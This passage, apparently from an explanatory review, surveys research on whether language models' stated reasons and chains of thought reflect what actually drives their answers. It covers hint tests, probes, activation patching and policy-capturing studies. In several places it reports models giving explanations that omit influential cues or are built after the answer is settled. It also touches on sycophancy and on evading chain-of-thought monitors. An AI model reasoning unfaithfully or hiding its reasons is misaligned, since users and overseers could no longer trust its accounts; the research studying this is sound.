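| Questions | Changed when cut short | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
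|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The algebra answers depended heavily on the reasoning, while the easy science answers hardly depended on it. On the logic problems, reasoning changed many answers without improving them overall. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion did, probably because the larger model could already answer more of the questions without reasoning.

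Filler text did not improve the model's accuracy, and paraphrasing its reasoning made almost no difference. This suggests that the model was not doing useful hidden computation as it wrote, and that its wording did not carry hidden information. But its reasoning averaged only four sentences, and current reasoning models can write hundreds of steps, so these results may not apply to them.

A model's answer can depend on its reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't name the cue behind the answer. Suppose the shorter journey leads a model to write an argument about rent, and that argument leads it to choose Alder Street. Deleting the argument might change the choice, even though the argument never mentions the journey. Zaman and Srivastava tested answers that had followed a hint the chain of thought didn't mention. They replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and counted it as faithful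 if the answer changed, but a change shows only that the model used the text.

A researcher could separate the two routes by changing the journey time in the prompt while keeping the old argument about rent. If the model still chooses Alder Street, the journey time probably affected the answer through the argument. If it switches, the journey time also affects the answer directly.

An unchanged answer also does not prove that the model ignored its reasoning. Someone who works out 7 × 8 on paper may also remember that it is 56, so taking away the paper would not change the answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers.

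### Reasoning after the answer has settled

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped several reasoning models after each sentence of their reasoning to see when the answer stopped changing. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, changed its answer during the reasoning in only 32% of cases on average, and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

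These averages combine tasks with very different results. If we exclude changes that lasted only a few sentences, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in 77% of numerical problems, 37% of cases where it had to write a search query, and 33% of multiple-choice questions. When it had to choose one tool from a list, it changed its answer in about 1% of cases, and it would almost always have picked the same tool without writing anything.

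Text that comes after a model last changes its answer may still have had a purpose. A model that checks its work and finds no error keeps its answer, and nobody can tell which change was the last until the reasoning ends. Datta and colleagues therefore also tried stopping the reasoning early, using a small classifier that predicted from the model's internal activity whether the answer would stay the same. This cut about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. Cutting 1,000 tokens on the numerical problems lowered it by about 4%. Most of the later text was therefore unnecessary, but some of it corrected mistakes.

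In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied whether a reader could tell when a model had settled on its answer. They used two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and tried three ways of identifying the final answer at each point in the reasoning. They made the model answer immediately. They also used a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict something from a model's internal activity. Finally, they had a *monitor*, another language model, read the text so far and name the answer the first model had committed to, if any.

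On MMLU questions, which mostly require recalling facts, the probe and the forced answers identified the model's final answer long before the monitor did. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had assigned more than 90% probability to the model's final answer from the start.

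On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 0.417 on the easier MMLU questions to 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, but for GPT-OSS it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227.

The probe's early success on MMLU may come from detecting which option is right, rather than which one the model has settled on, because the model's final answers to easy questions are usually right. Forced answers are better evidence, because they show what the model would have answered at that point. The monitor was instructed to wait for a commitment, so it was bound to be late whenever the model discussed every option before naming one.

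Some of the text did reflect real uncertainty. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted an answer that was right for Python 2, then switched when the model noted the difference between the versions in its reasoning. Across DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers, signs of reconsideration such as backtracking were about half as common per step when the probe was confident throughout. However, these signs did not reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction, so a reader can't use them to tell exactly when the model changed its answer.

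OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability, or how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its chain of thought, fell in GPT-6 Astra.

Written steps should matter most when a model cannot solve the task without them. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain that such tasks exist because a model's fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can complete before it produces a token. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model use it as input for the next step. One meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks in the survey found that chains of thought helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. Lanham and colleagues similarly found that reasoning changed the answer to a sum more often when the model had more numbers to add.

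In *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors*, Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) studied tasks that models need written reasoning to perform well. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cite this study in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* as evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful on such tasks.

That should reassure Mara very little, because comparing two flats on rent and journey time takes few dependent steps, and a model can probably do it without writing anything. None of these experiments had models choose between options based on personal preference. The tool-selection task comes closest, and in that task the answer almost never changed.

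### Which steps changed the answer

A long chain of thought may contain only a few steps that affect the answer. To find them, Du and colleagues measured how much each step changed the probability that the model would reach its eventual answer:

importance of a step = *P*(final answer | reasoning up to and including the step) − *P*(final answer | reasoning before the step)

The researchers estimated the probability at each step by letting the model finish its reasoning from there 50 times. With so few runs, neighbouring steps can easily differ by 10 percentage points by chance, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts. They counted a step as consequential only if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the probability by more than 10 points.

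Two steps in one geometry solution show why a step's importance is hard to judge from its text. One checks for an error in the problem setup, and the other checks whether point A has the wrong coordinates. Both look routine, but the first left the probability of the final answer unchanged, while the second exposed a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

The main experiments used small Qwen models and problems from six mathematics benchmarks. For the smallest model, only about 1.8% of steps were consequential. Other language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, served as the readers and rated every step from −1 to 1. Du and colleagues then scored how well the ratings picked out the consequential steps. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.02. Because the measured importances also contain errors, the researchers used half of the runs to predict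 the results of the other half, which gave a realistic maximum score of roughly 0.5 to 0.65.

Without special training, even the best reader reached only about a ninth of that maximum. Training the readers on measured importances helped, but the improvement depended on whether the solution was right:

| Readers' score | Solutions with a wrong final answer | Solutions with a right final answer |
|---|---|---|
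| After training | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Realistic maximum | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

Wrong solutions may have been easier for the readers because the model often produced its wrong answer suddenly at the end, a step that is easy to learn to flag. In the right solutions, the readers mostly failed to find the steps that led to the answer.

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of importance. Du and colleagues point out that if a model working out a logical expression always calculates a certain part correctly, that step has an importance of zero, because the model would have reached the right answer from the point before it anyway. A reader might mark the step as important because the solution needs it, even though it didn't make the answer more likely. The study had no human readers, so it cannot show whether people would do better.

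Du and colleagues used the same measure to test the effect of a cue. They gave a small Qwen model 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong, with and without a hint that the writer was not. The hint raised the share of answers in the writer's favour from 37% to 95%, and lowered the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. The hint had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began, so even a step that mentioned it made little difference.

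These methods have no ready counterpart for people. Researchers can interrupt Mara halfway through deciding and ask which flat she would take, but they can't return her to the same state and let her finish 50 times. They also can't delete one of her thoughts, or replace it with a mistaken one, and watch her carry on. The choice blindness experiments come closest, but they changed people's beliefs about a choice they had already made.

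### Information a model encodes but does not use

To see how a cue affects an answer when the model writes no reasoning, researchers have to look at the model's computation. In each layer, a model computes a long list of numbers for every token. This list is the model's *internal state* at that point. If a probe can use these numbers to predict something in new cases, such as whether a statement is true, the state contains that information. But the answer may not depend on it. A probe could probably recover a flat's floor area from the model's state after the model processes the description, even if floor area never affects the model's choice.

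To show that an answer depends on a model's internal state, researchers have to change that state. In *activation patching*, they replace the state at selected tokens and layers with one from another run or another version of the model. In *steering*, they shift the state in a chosen direction. If the answer changes, the altered state influences it. The result can still mislead, because the change may create a combination of internal states that never occurs in normal use.

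Laubrock uses probes and interventions to divide the lens model into two parts. In the first, the language model encodes the cues in its internal states, and in the second, it turns those states into an answer.

The main task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Laubrock tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, which had learned only to predict text, and their *post-trained* versions, which developers had trained further to act as assistants. The models answered directly, without a chain of thought. Each text's score was the difference between the log probabilities of "AI" and "human" as the answer. A measure called *d′* shows how well the scores separate the two kinds of text:

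*d′* = √2 · *z*(*A*)

Here *A* is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, and *z* converts that probability into standard deviations. A *d′* of 0 means the scores separate the texts no better than chance, and 1.35 means the AI text scores higher about 83% of the time. A negative value means the human text usually scores higher.

| Texts | Probes (median) | Answers of base models | Answers of post-trained models |
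|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The probes separated the texts well, but most of the models' answers were close to chance or below it. To produce the below-chance results, the models must have been treating some features of human writing as signs of AI. A general tendency to answer "human" cannot explain those results, because it would lower every text's score equally and leave the order unchanged.

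For the chat messages, Laubrock identified some of these features by comparing the weight the models gave to each of 34 text properties with how those properties actually related to authorship. The match between the two, called *G* in the lens model equation, was between −0.49 and −0.61 for four of the post-trained models. These models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI, although the AI messages in this set were, if anything, less formal than the human ones.

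The probes could succeed without much processing by the models because the cues were already in the texts. A simple classifier using only word frequencies reached a *d′* of 1.73 on the chat messages, better than the typical probe. The models kept the cues in their internal states but did not use them properly.

### How post-training changes the use of a cue

Post-training made the authorship judgments worse on average. With identical prompts, *d′* fell in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version, and the average change across the six model families was −0.34. The average change over three wordings of the prompt was similar (−0.29), but *d′* fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. A single model tested with a single prompt might therefore not show the decline.

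In another task, post-training had the opposite effect. The models judged whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. Probes on the base models separated true from false statements with a *d′* of 4.54, the maximum possible with that number of statements. But the OLMo 2 base model's answers had a *d′* of only 0.80, and the Apertus base model's answers were worse than chance, at −0.88. After *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, the scores for the answers rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus. The Apertus base model is the clearest evidence here that a model may not properly use a cue that a probe can decode, because its answers favoured the false statements even though the probe separated them from the true ones.

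Laubrock then used activation patching to find where fine-tuning had changed the authorship judgments. Halfway through the network, he exchanged internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of a model while it judged textbook summaries. Exchanging the states at the summary's tokens had no effect, but exchanging them at the later tokens, which contained the question and the prompt for an answer, transferred the whole difference between the versions. The fine-tuned Apertus model's score, for example, rose from −0.04 to 0.41, almost matching the base model's 0.43. So by that depth, the versions differed in how they used the information about the summary.

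The division was less clear in earlier layers, where the states at the summary's tokens carried part of the difference in Apertus. For the negated statements in OLMo 2, the states at the statement's tokens carried up to 82% of the improvement at layer 12. Fine-tuning can therefore also change how a model encodes the text. Combining layers from the two versions sometimes produced worse judgments than either version did alone, so these experiments are more reliable for identifying which parts carry the difference than for explaining how the model computes it.

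To test whether training data can cause such changes, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgments of news articles. One group of models received correct labels and another received random ones.

| Test texts | *d′* after correct labels | *d′* after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| New news articles | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
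| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training with correct labels greatly improved the models' judgments of news and textbooks but made their judgments of chat messages worse than chance. Probes could still distinguish AI-written from human-written chat messages about as well as before. The models had probably learned to rely on features that indicate AI authorship in news but human authorship in chats. A probe that Laubrock had fitted to news in the base model also tended to rank the chat messages in reverse, with a *d′* of −0.44. After training with correct labels, the models' scores for individual chat messages correlated at 0.68 with that probe's predictions, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels.

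This may also help explain why post-training improved one judgment and damaged the other. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. However, the search could have missed requests that were worded differently, and the training experiment did not reproduce the decline after OLMo 2's official fine-tuning.

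Post-training also changed how strongly the models responded to an explicit cue. Laubrock told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. For an ideal judge, moving from one figure to the other should raise the log odds of answering "AI" by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The base models' scores moved by only 6% to 51% of the amount they should have, while those of five of the six post-trained models moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. But post-trained models also gave more extreme scores in general, so these movements aren't directly comparable, just as Mara's raw weights weren't comparable with those of her more erratic brother. Relative to the spread of each model's own scores, the response was still larger after post-training in five of the six families, but the increase was smaller. In one of those five, there was no increase when Laubrock reworded the cue.

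Laubrock cannot share the texts used in the authorship tests because of copyright and privacy, so other researchers cannot repeat the authorship tests exactly. They can repeat the main tests on negated statements, which use public data.

A model may also be unable to report some of the information it uses. Laubrock describes work by Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who identified a small part of a model's internal representations that the model can put into words, and found that post-training shapes what this part contains. If a cue affects the answer from outside this part, the model might never mention it in an explanation, however the user asks. To confirm that in a particular case, researchers would have to change the cue's representation outside this part and show that the answer changes while the stated reason does not.

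## What models say mattered compared with what their choices show

A hint test checks a model's account of one planted cue. To check the reasons a model gives for an ordinary choice, such as picking Alder Street over Birch Street, researchers need to know how much each cue influences its choices. They can estimate this with policy capturing, ask the model what mattered, and compare its answer with the estimates, as psychologists did with clinicians and stockbrokers.

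### Finding the cue behind each choice

Freedman and Toni asked models to choose between pairs of drugs, public policies and software tools. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The drugs, for example, differed in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the prompt asked which would most improve patients' outcomes over five years. They kept only pairs in which each option was better on at least one attribute, and made the goals vague enough that no answer was clearly right.

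The researchers tested four models, each with "thinking" on and off. For each subject, a model answered 400 pairs for estimating its weights and 100 new pairs for testing. Each pair appeared in four versions, which changed the order of the attributes and of the two options, and the model answered each version three times. Each answer was one line with the letter of the model's choice and then the attribute it named as most important, such as "A. Safety."

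The researchers coded low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1, and fitted a logistic regression to the differences between the options. An attribute's contribution is its weight times the difference between the options on that attribute. The revealed driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the predicted option. The example below uses invented weights.

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
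|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | high | medium | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Adherence | medium | medium | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Safety | low | medium | −1 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Durability | high | low | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The contributions add up to log odds of 1.9 in favour of drug A, or a probability of about 87% if the model doesn't tend to favour the first or second option. Durability is the driver because the drugs differ by two levels on it, even though its weight is only about half that of efficacy. A model that named efficacy as the driver would be wrong by this rule, although efficacy contributed almost as much.

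### How often the named cue matched

The regression correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices on new pairs, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all four attributes equally. The attribute that the model named matched the revealed driver only 61.0% of the time. The result was almost the same when the same model, in a separate conversation, scored how decisive each attribute was from 0 to 1. The top-scoring attribute matched the revealed driver 61.3% of the time.

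When the researchers replaced the drugs' durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named that attribute in at most 0.3% of their answers, so they were not naming attributes at random.

The difference between 80.4% and 61.0% exaggerates how inaccurate the reports were. When the regression predicts the wrong choice, the driver is an attribute that favours the option the model rejected, so a sensible reason for the model's actual choice cannot match it. These cases could account for up to half of the mismatches. If they account for half, the named attribute matched the driver in about 76% of the cases where the regression predicted the choice correctly.

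However, guessing would also produce many matches. If each level was equally likely, each option was better on exactly one attribute in about a quarter of the pairs, leaving only one sensible reason for either choice. Someone who knew which option the model had chosen, and picked at random from the attributes in its favour, would name the driver roughly 60% to 75% of the time when the regression predicted the choice correctly. Freedman and Toni do not make this comparison, which is similar to the comparison with observers that Nisbett and Wilson recommended for studies of people. Without it, an overall match rate of 61% is weak evidence that the models could report what had driven their choices.

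Models also differed widely in how often they named the driver. GPT-5-nano without thinking named it in only 36.8% of its answers about software, which is worse than the guesser would do, although the regression predicted 86.5% of its choices. GPT-5-mini with thinking named it in 85.2% of its answers about policies. Thinking raised the match rate by 5 to 20 percentage points in all nine comparisons for the two GPT-5 models and Qwen3-14B. It lowered the rate for Ministral-3-14B, but the thinking version of that model was trained separately, and its choices were also harder to predict.

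In many of the mismatches, two attributes contributed almost equally, like efficacy and durability in the example. Freedman and Toni sorted the answers by the gap between the two largest contributions to the option the model chose. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42.0% of answers in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11.0% in the quarter with the largest. Part of this decline is automatic, because an option that is better on only one attribute tends to have a large gap and also leaves the model with only one sensible reason to give. The mismatches in the quarter with the largest gaps are harder to explain, because one attribute clearly contributed the most.

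### Removing the named cue and the inferred one

So far, reports have been judged against a regression, which may itself be wrong. When a report and the regression disagree, editing the options can help show which is right. Freedman and Toni did this for three combinations of model and subject, with the models answering without thinking in all three. They either deleted an attribute from both options or set it to medium for both, and checked whether the choice changed. The table shows the results for the 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the driver.

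| Edit | Choices changed by editing the driver | Choices changed by editing the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set it to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

This test matters most because it does not assume that either the regression or the report is correct. If the models had reported their reasons accurately and the regression had been wrong, editing the named attribute should have changed more choices than editing the driver, but it changed far fewer. The results were similar for both kinds of edit, so the finding does not depend on how a model reacts to missing information.

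The named attributes may still have had some influence, since editing them changed about a third of the choices. But some choices would have changed by chance, as in hint tests. Chance changes affect both columns, so the difference between them, 23 to 29 percentage points, is more informative than either figure alone. The test also doesn't show whether models with thinking, which mostly gave better reports, would do better here.

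### Reasons for recommending a hotel

When people ask a model for a recommendation, it usually explains its choice in a sentence or two rather than naming a single attribute. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) studied such explanations in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* They gave twelve models 3,024 sets of five invented hotels and asked them to recommend one hotel from each set and give a reason. They randomized seven attributes of each hotel and its position in the list to estimate an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each one.

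| Change | Effect on the probability of a recommendation (percentage points) | Share of total importance |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 | 35.7% |
| Price of $249 a night instead of $129 | −30.0 | 33.8% |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 | 13.1% |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 | 9.4% |
| Fifth in the list instead of first | −3.7 | 4.1% |
| Part of a chain instead of independent | −1.8 | 2.0% |
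| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 | 1.7% |
| Management responds to reviews | +0.1 | 0.1% |

The last column shows each effect's size as a share of the sum of all effect sizes. These shares depend on the range of values in the experiment. If prices had varied only between $129 and $149, price would have looked much less important.

Baig and colleagues measured stated importance by counting how often each model's reasons mentioned each attribute. They then compared the ranking of attributes by mentions with the ranking by revealed importance. The rank correlation was between 0.59 and 0.85 for every model, so the reasons were a fair guide to what mattered overall.

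But even when the overall correlation is good, the stated reasons can omit something important, as they did in Matton and colleagues' tests. List position appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons, although it affected the recommendations more than chain membership or the age of the latest review did. Its average effect was small because most models almost ignored it, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 percentage points. The models also rarely mentioned the number of reviews, which had a larger average effect than position.

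The shoppers who chose between identical stockings did not mention position either. The question may partly explain both omissions, because someone who asks why a hotel is a good choice expects to hear about its merits, and being first in a list is not one. But a traveller who relies on Gemini's recommendation would still want to know that Gemini might have recommended another hotel if the list had been in a different order.

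The models made the opposite error with brands. One model mentioned the brand or chain in up to 55% of its reasons, although chain membership accounted for only 2.0% of the total importance. The 2.0% is an average over all the models, however, so chain membership may have mattered more to that one. Counting mentions is also a crude measure, because a model might write that it recommends "a highly rated chain hotel" just to describe the hotel.

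Models weighed the attributes in almost the same way when they were asked for the reason before the recommendation. Asking in this order shifted each effect by at most 0.8 percentage points.

Baig and colleagues also conclude that the models gave more weight than people do to environmental certificates, and less to brands and management responses. They took their human benchmark from earlier literature, including a meta-analysis of hotel performance and a conjoint study of environmental labels, and did not show their hotels to any people. The earlier studies used different hotels and often measured different quantities, such as the percentage change in a hotel's performance for each 1% change in its rating. At best, they allow a rough comparison of how people and models rank these factors.

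The prompts also affected the weight of the certificate. In a third of the sets, the traveller said sustainability mattered to them. The certificate was worth about $65 a night in those sets and $37 to $39 in the others. A fair comparison with people would give them the same hotels and instructions.

Baig and colleagues also count one failed prediction as a success. They predicted that chain membership would make a recommendation more likely, but it made one less likely, by 1.8 percentage points. They list the prediction as supported because their test checked only whether the effect differed from zero. They also state that no result went in the wrong direction. Without this prediction, at most nine of their twelve predictions succeeded, instead of ten.

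There are other reasons to want an independent replication. Two of the three researchers work for a travel company, which also paid for the use of the models. Eight of the eleven retested models made the same recommendation every time they were given the same set, although the settings allowed some randomness. This is surprising because the hotels differ at random and some of the choices should be close.

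### Recognizing a cue without using it

A model can correctly identify a relevant cue and still ignore it in its decision. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested this with invented scenarios in which two sources disagree about a fact, such as where an object is. One source has been right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in only 4 of 8. In one conversation, the researchers asked which source had the better record. In another, they asked which claim to accept. They then swapped the two records and asked again:

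effect of the record = *P*(accept B | B's source has the better record) − *P*(accept B | A's source has the better record)

An effect of 100 percentage points means the model always sided with the better source, and zero means the swap made no difference overall. The table shows six of the thirteen models.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records (percentage points) |
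|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

All six models almost always knew which source had the better record, but they differed enormously in whether they used it.

GPT-6 Sol may still give sources' records only a small weight in general. The two claims were equally well supported in other respects, so even a small weight could decide every case. A model with an effect of zero may also give the record some weight, but not enough to overcome another cue, such as the order of the reports. Zhang and colleagues found that a cue's effect can depend heavily on the scenario. Whether two reports came from separate pieces of evidence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 0.7 percentage points in one set of scenarios and by 42.3 in another.

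The researchers then tested whether they could make three Qwen models use the record. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the record's effect on Qwen3.5-27B from 1.0 to 25.6 percentage points. Organizing the same facts by source added nothing, but including a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. Results for Qwen3.6-27B were similar, so both larger models could use the record but did not do so by default. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly responded to the record in any version, although the rule did make it more sensitive to whether the reports were independent.

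The experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows why a plausible reason is weak evidence of what affected a model's choice. A model that knows which source is more reliable can cite reliability as its reason, whether or not reliability affected its choice. The experiment does not measure how accurate the models' reasons are, because the models were not asked to explain their choices.

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, found a similar gap for facts that the models had to recall. They asked ten open models for individual numbers, such as the length of a river or the height of a mountain. In separate prompts, they asked the models to compare two of these, such as which of two rivers is longer. The models' answers often contradicted their own numbers, and the models would have been right more often if they had compared those numbers.

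Three other cues helped to explain their answers: which item came first, which was more famous, and which tended to appear in text with words such as "longest". To separate these cues from knowledge, Lehmann and colleagues selected pairs in which each cue pointed to the right answer half of the time, independently of the others. They then calculated:

risk ratio = accuracy when the cue points to the right answer / accuracy when it points to the wrong one

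A ratio of 1 means the cue has no effect. The order of the items had the largest effect of the three, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest Qwen model tested. Fame had a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.25. The models' own numbers had a ratio of around 1.5 for the largest models but mattered less for smaller ones. For the smallest models, a regression using only the three cues predicted their answers better than their own numbers did.

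Larger models relied on their numbers more when those numbers were accurate or far apart, so they ignored them mainly when doing so would do less harm. But the largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, and more recent models may behave differently.

Letting the Qwen models reason first raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and increased how often their answers agreed with their numbers by about the same amount, but some contradictions remained. When Lehmann and colleagues read some of the reasoning, they found cases where the model seemed to pick an answer first and then produce numbers to support it, although a reader would think the numbers had decided the answer.

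### Teaching a model weights and asking for them back

Testing reports would be easier if researchers knew a model's weights in advance. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came close to this by training models to have particular weights. The experiment had four steps:

1. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100. Macbeth might strongly prefer low ceilings, for example.
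2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights.
3. They had the models make new choices on behalf of each decision-maker, and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that the models had actually learned.
4. In new conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

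The learned weights correlated strongly with the intended ones, at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The weights the models reported correlated only moderately with the learned ones, at 0.54 and 0.50. A correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the learned weights.

The weights were random, so the fine-tuned models could not work them out from what people usually like. When the original models, without fine-tuning, answered the same questions, their reports correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models also could not look back at their choices, because they made their choices and reported their weights in different conversations.

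Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report weights by showing them the correct weights for 50 of the decision-makers. They tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This is close to the accuracy that Morris and colleagues found in people choosing homes, although no experimenter had given those people their preferences.

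The training also made the models' reports more accurate for preferences that the researchers had not taught them. The models made choices for 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would buy, and then reported how much weight they had given each factor. Training raised the correlation between the reported weights and those shown by their choices from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

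| Weights | Model | Before training on reports | After training on reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught by the researchers | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Taught by the researchers | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The model's own | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| The model's own | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

### Self-knowledge or inference

A model can accurately report what drove its choices without observing its own decision process. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the choices may also have taught the models to give the matching reports, and they take no position on whether the models introspect.

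For example, the training may have taught the model that Macbeth likes low ceilings, as it might learn a fact about a friend. The model could then use this fact both to choose for Macbeth and to describe his weights. Its report would be accurate because it drew on the same fact as the choice, not because the model had examined how it chose.

Both explanations predict accurate reports under normal conditions, but they predict different reports if researchers altered the model's internal states during the decision so that ceiling height no longer affected the choice. A model that could observe its decision process should then report a lower weight for ceiling height, while one that was recalling a fact about Macbeth would report the same weight as before.

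The results for the models' own preferences are even easier to explain by inference. Common sense probably shapes both what a model chooses for Jean Valjean and what it says about his priorities, so another model with similar common sense might predict the first model's weights just as well. The experiment with random weights ruled out this explanation, but the one with the models' own preferences did not.

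Plunkett and colleagues describe a better test of privileged knowledge, which Felix Binder and colleagues carried out in 2024. Binder's team trained models to predict their own answers and found that each model predicted its answers better than other models could. But a model could succeed by working out its answer and then describing it, without knowing the reasons for it. Researchers could apply the same test to how much weight a model gives each piece of information, by training a second model on the first model's choices and comparing the two models' descriptions of the first model's weights.

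Training on examples of correct reports may have improved the models' use of the scale as well as their knowledge of the weights. For instance, the examples may have shown them that weights can be strongly negative, which would have helped them express knowledge they already had. More accurate reports help predict a model's choices in either case, but the distinction matters when someone relies on a report about choices that nobody has checked.

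### Training reports and choices to agree

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose making this kind of training much more general. Developers usually train a model by scoring each answer separately. A score of this kind cannot detect that a model gives one reason and acts on another, because each response may look fine by itself. Pres and colleagues therefore suggest scoring sets of related responses for *self-consistency*. One version of their proposal adds this score to the usual training objective:

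maximize: ordinary objective + *λ* · average consistency

The consistency score could be 0 when a set of responses is consistent and −1 when it is not, and *λ* is the weight on this score. The ordinary objective is necessary because a model could be perfectly consistent by giving the same useless answer to everything.

In the flat example, the model gives the rent as its reason, but its real reason is the journey. Training could remove this mismatch in two ways. *Self-description*, as Pres and colleagues call it, changes the report to fit the behaviour, so the model would learn to name the journey. *Self-alignment* changes the behaviour to fit the report, so the model would learn to choose by rent. Mara would get an accurate reason either way, but only self-alignment would change which flat the model recommends.

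The same approach could remove the effect of an irrelevant cue instead of teaching the model to report it. Developers could show a model the same hotels in two different orders and lower its score if its recommendation changed. Pres and colleagues discuss this mainly for *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with the user. In that case, the answer should stay the same when only the user's stated opinion changes. But they cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which this kind of training made models more sycophantic.

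Consistency is also weaker than faithfulness. A model could learn to give matching answers on the kinds of cases in its training and still give wrong reasons elsewhere. Developers could detect this only by testing the model on decisions and cues they had kept out of training.

It is also unclear whether training models to report how they weigh known attributes would help them report the influence of cues that nobody lists. Plunkett and colleagues asked about the five attributes that described each option, but not about the order of the options. A model trained in this way might accurately report its weights for rent and journey time, yet fail to mention that it favours the first flat in the list. Researchers could test this by training a model to report its weights for ordinary attributes, then measuring its preference for the first option and asking it about that preference.

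## People and models choosing between products, gambles and exceptions to rules

The best way to test whether people and language models weigh cues alike is to give both the same cases. Some researchers reuse people's answers to those cases from an earlier study. Others give models new cases and compare their choices with earlier findings about people on different cases. Differences found this way are harder to interpret, because weights estimated from choices depend partly on the cases, as in the restaurant example.

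### How wording changes the choice of a product

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tests a theory by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues about how context affects people's choices, using choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. According to the theory, a shopper first works out what kind of purchase this is by recalling similar ones. Jam may seem like a treat in an organic farm shop and a staple in a convenience store. A shopper who sees it as a treat cares more about quality and less about price, so the more expensive jam becomes more attractive.

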